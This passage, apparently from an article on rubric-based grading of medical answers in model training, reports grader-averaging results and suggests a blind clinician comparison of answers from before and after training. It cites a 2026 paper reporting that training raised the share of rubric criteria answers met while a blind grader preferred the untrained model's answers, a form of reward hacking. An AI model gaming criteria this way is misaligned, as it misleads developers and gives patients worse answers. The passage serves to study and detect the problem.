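The researchers then averaged the scores of two graders, which gave a result of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 that the graders had produced alone. When they also cancelled the effect of answers on which the two scores differed by more than 30% of the scale, about 5% of all answers, the result rose to 0.347. With a different pair of graders and extra weight for whichever grader was more confident, it reached 0.364.

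Discarding disputed answers beat the better single grader by less than one percentage point, which is too small a gain to be sure of. The graders also shared one rubric, so the experiment provides little evidence about disagreement between the people who write rubrics. If experts disagreed about surgery, discarding the disputed answers would leave the model with its original leaning, as giving them equal credit does.

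None of the remedies prevents a model from learning to satisfy criteria without giving better answers. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training raised the share of criteria that answers met, but that a grader who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. The paper's solution, regrouping the criteria before training, made answers more appropriate without reducing the number of criteria they met.

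Developers can run the same check with clinicians. A doctor who had no part in writing the rubric could compare answers from before and after training without seeing the criteria or knowing which answers came first. If the doctor prefers the earlier answers, the rubric is at fault, even if a good doctor wrote it. For preference-sensitive questions, it would be better to ask several doctors with different habits, because a surgeon who, like the author, favors early operations may see nothing wrong.
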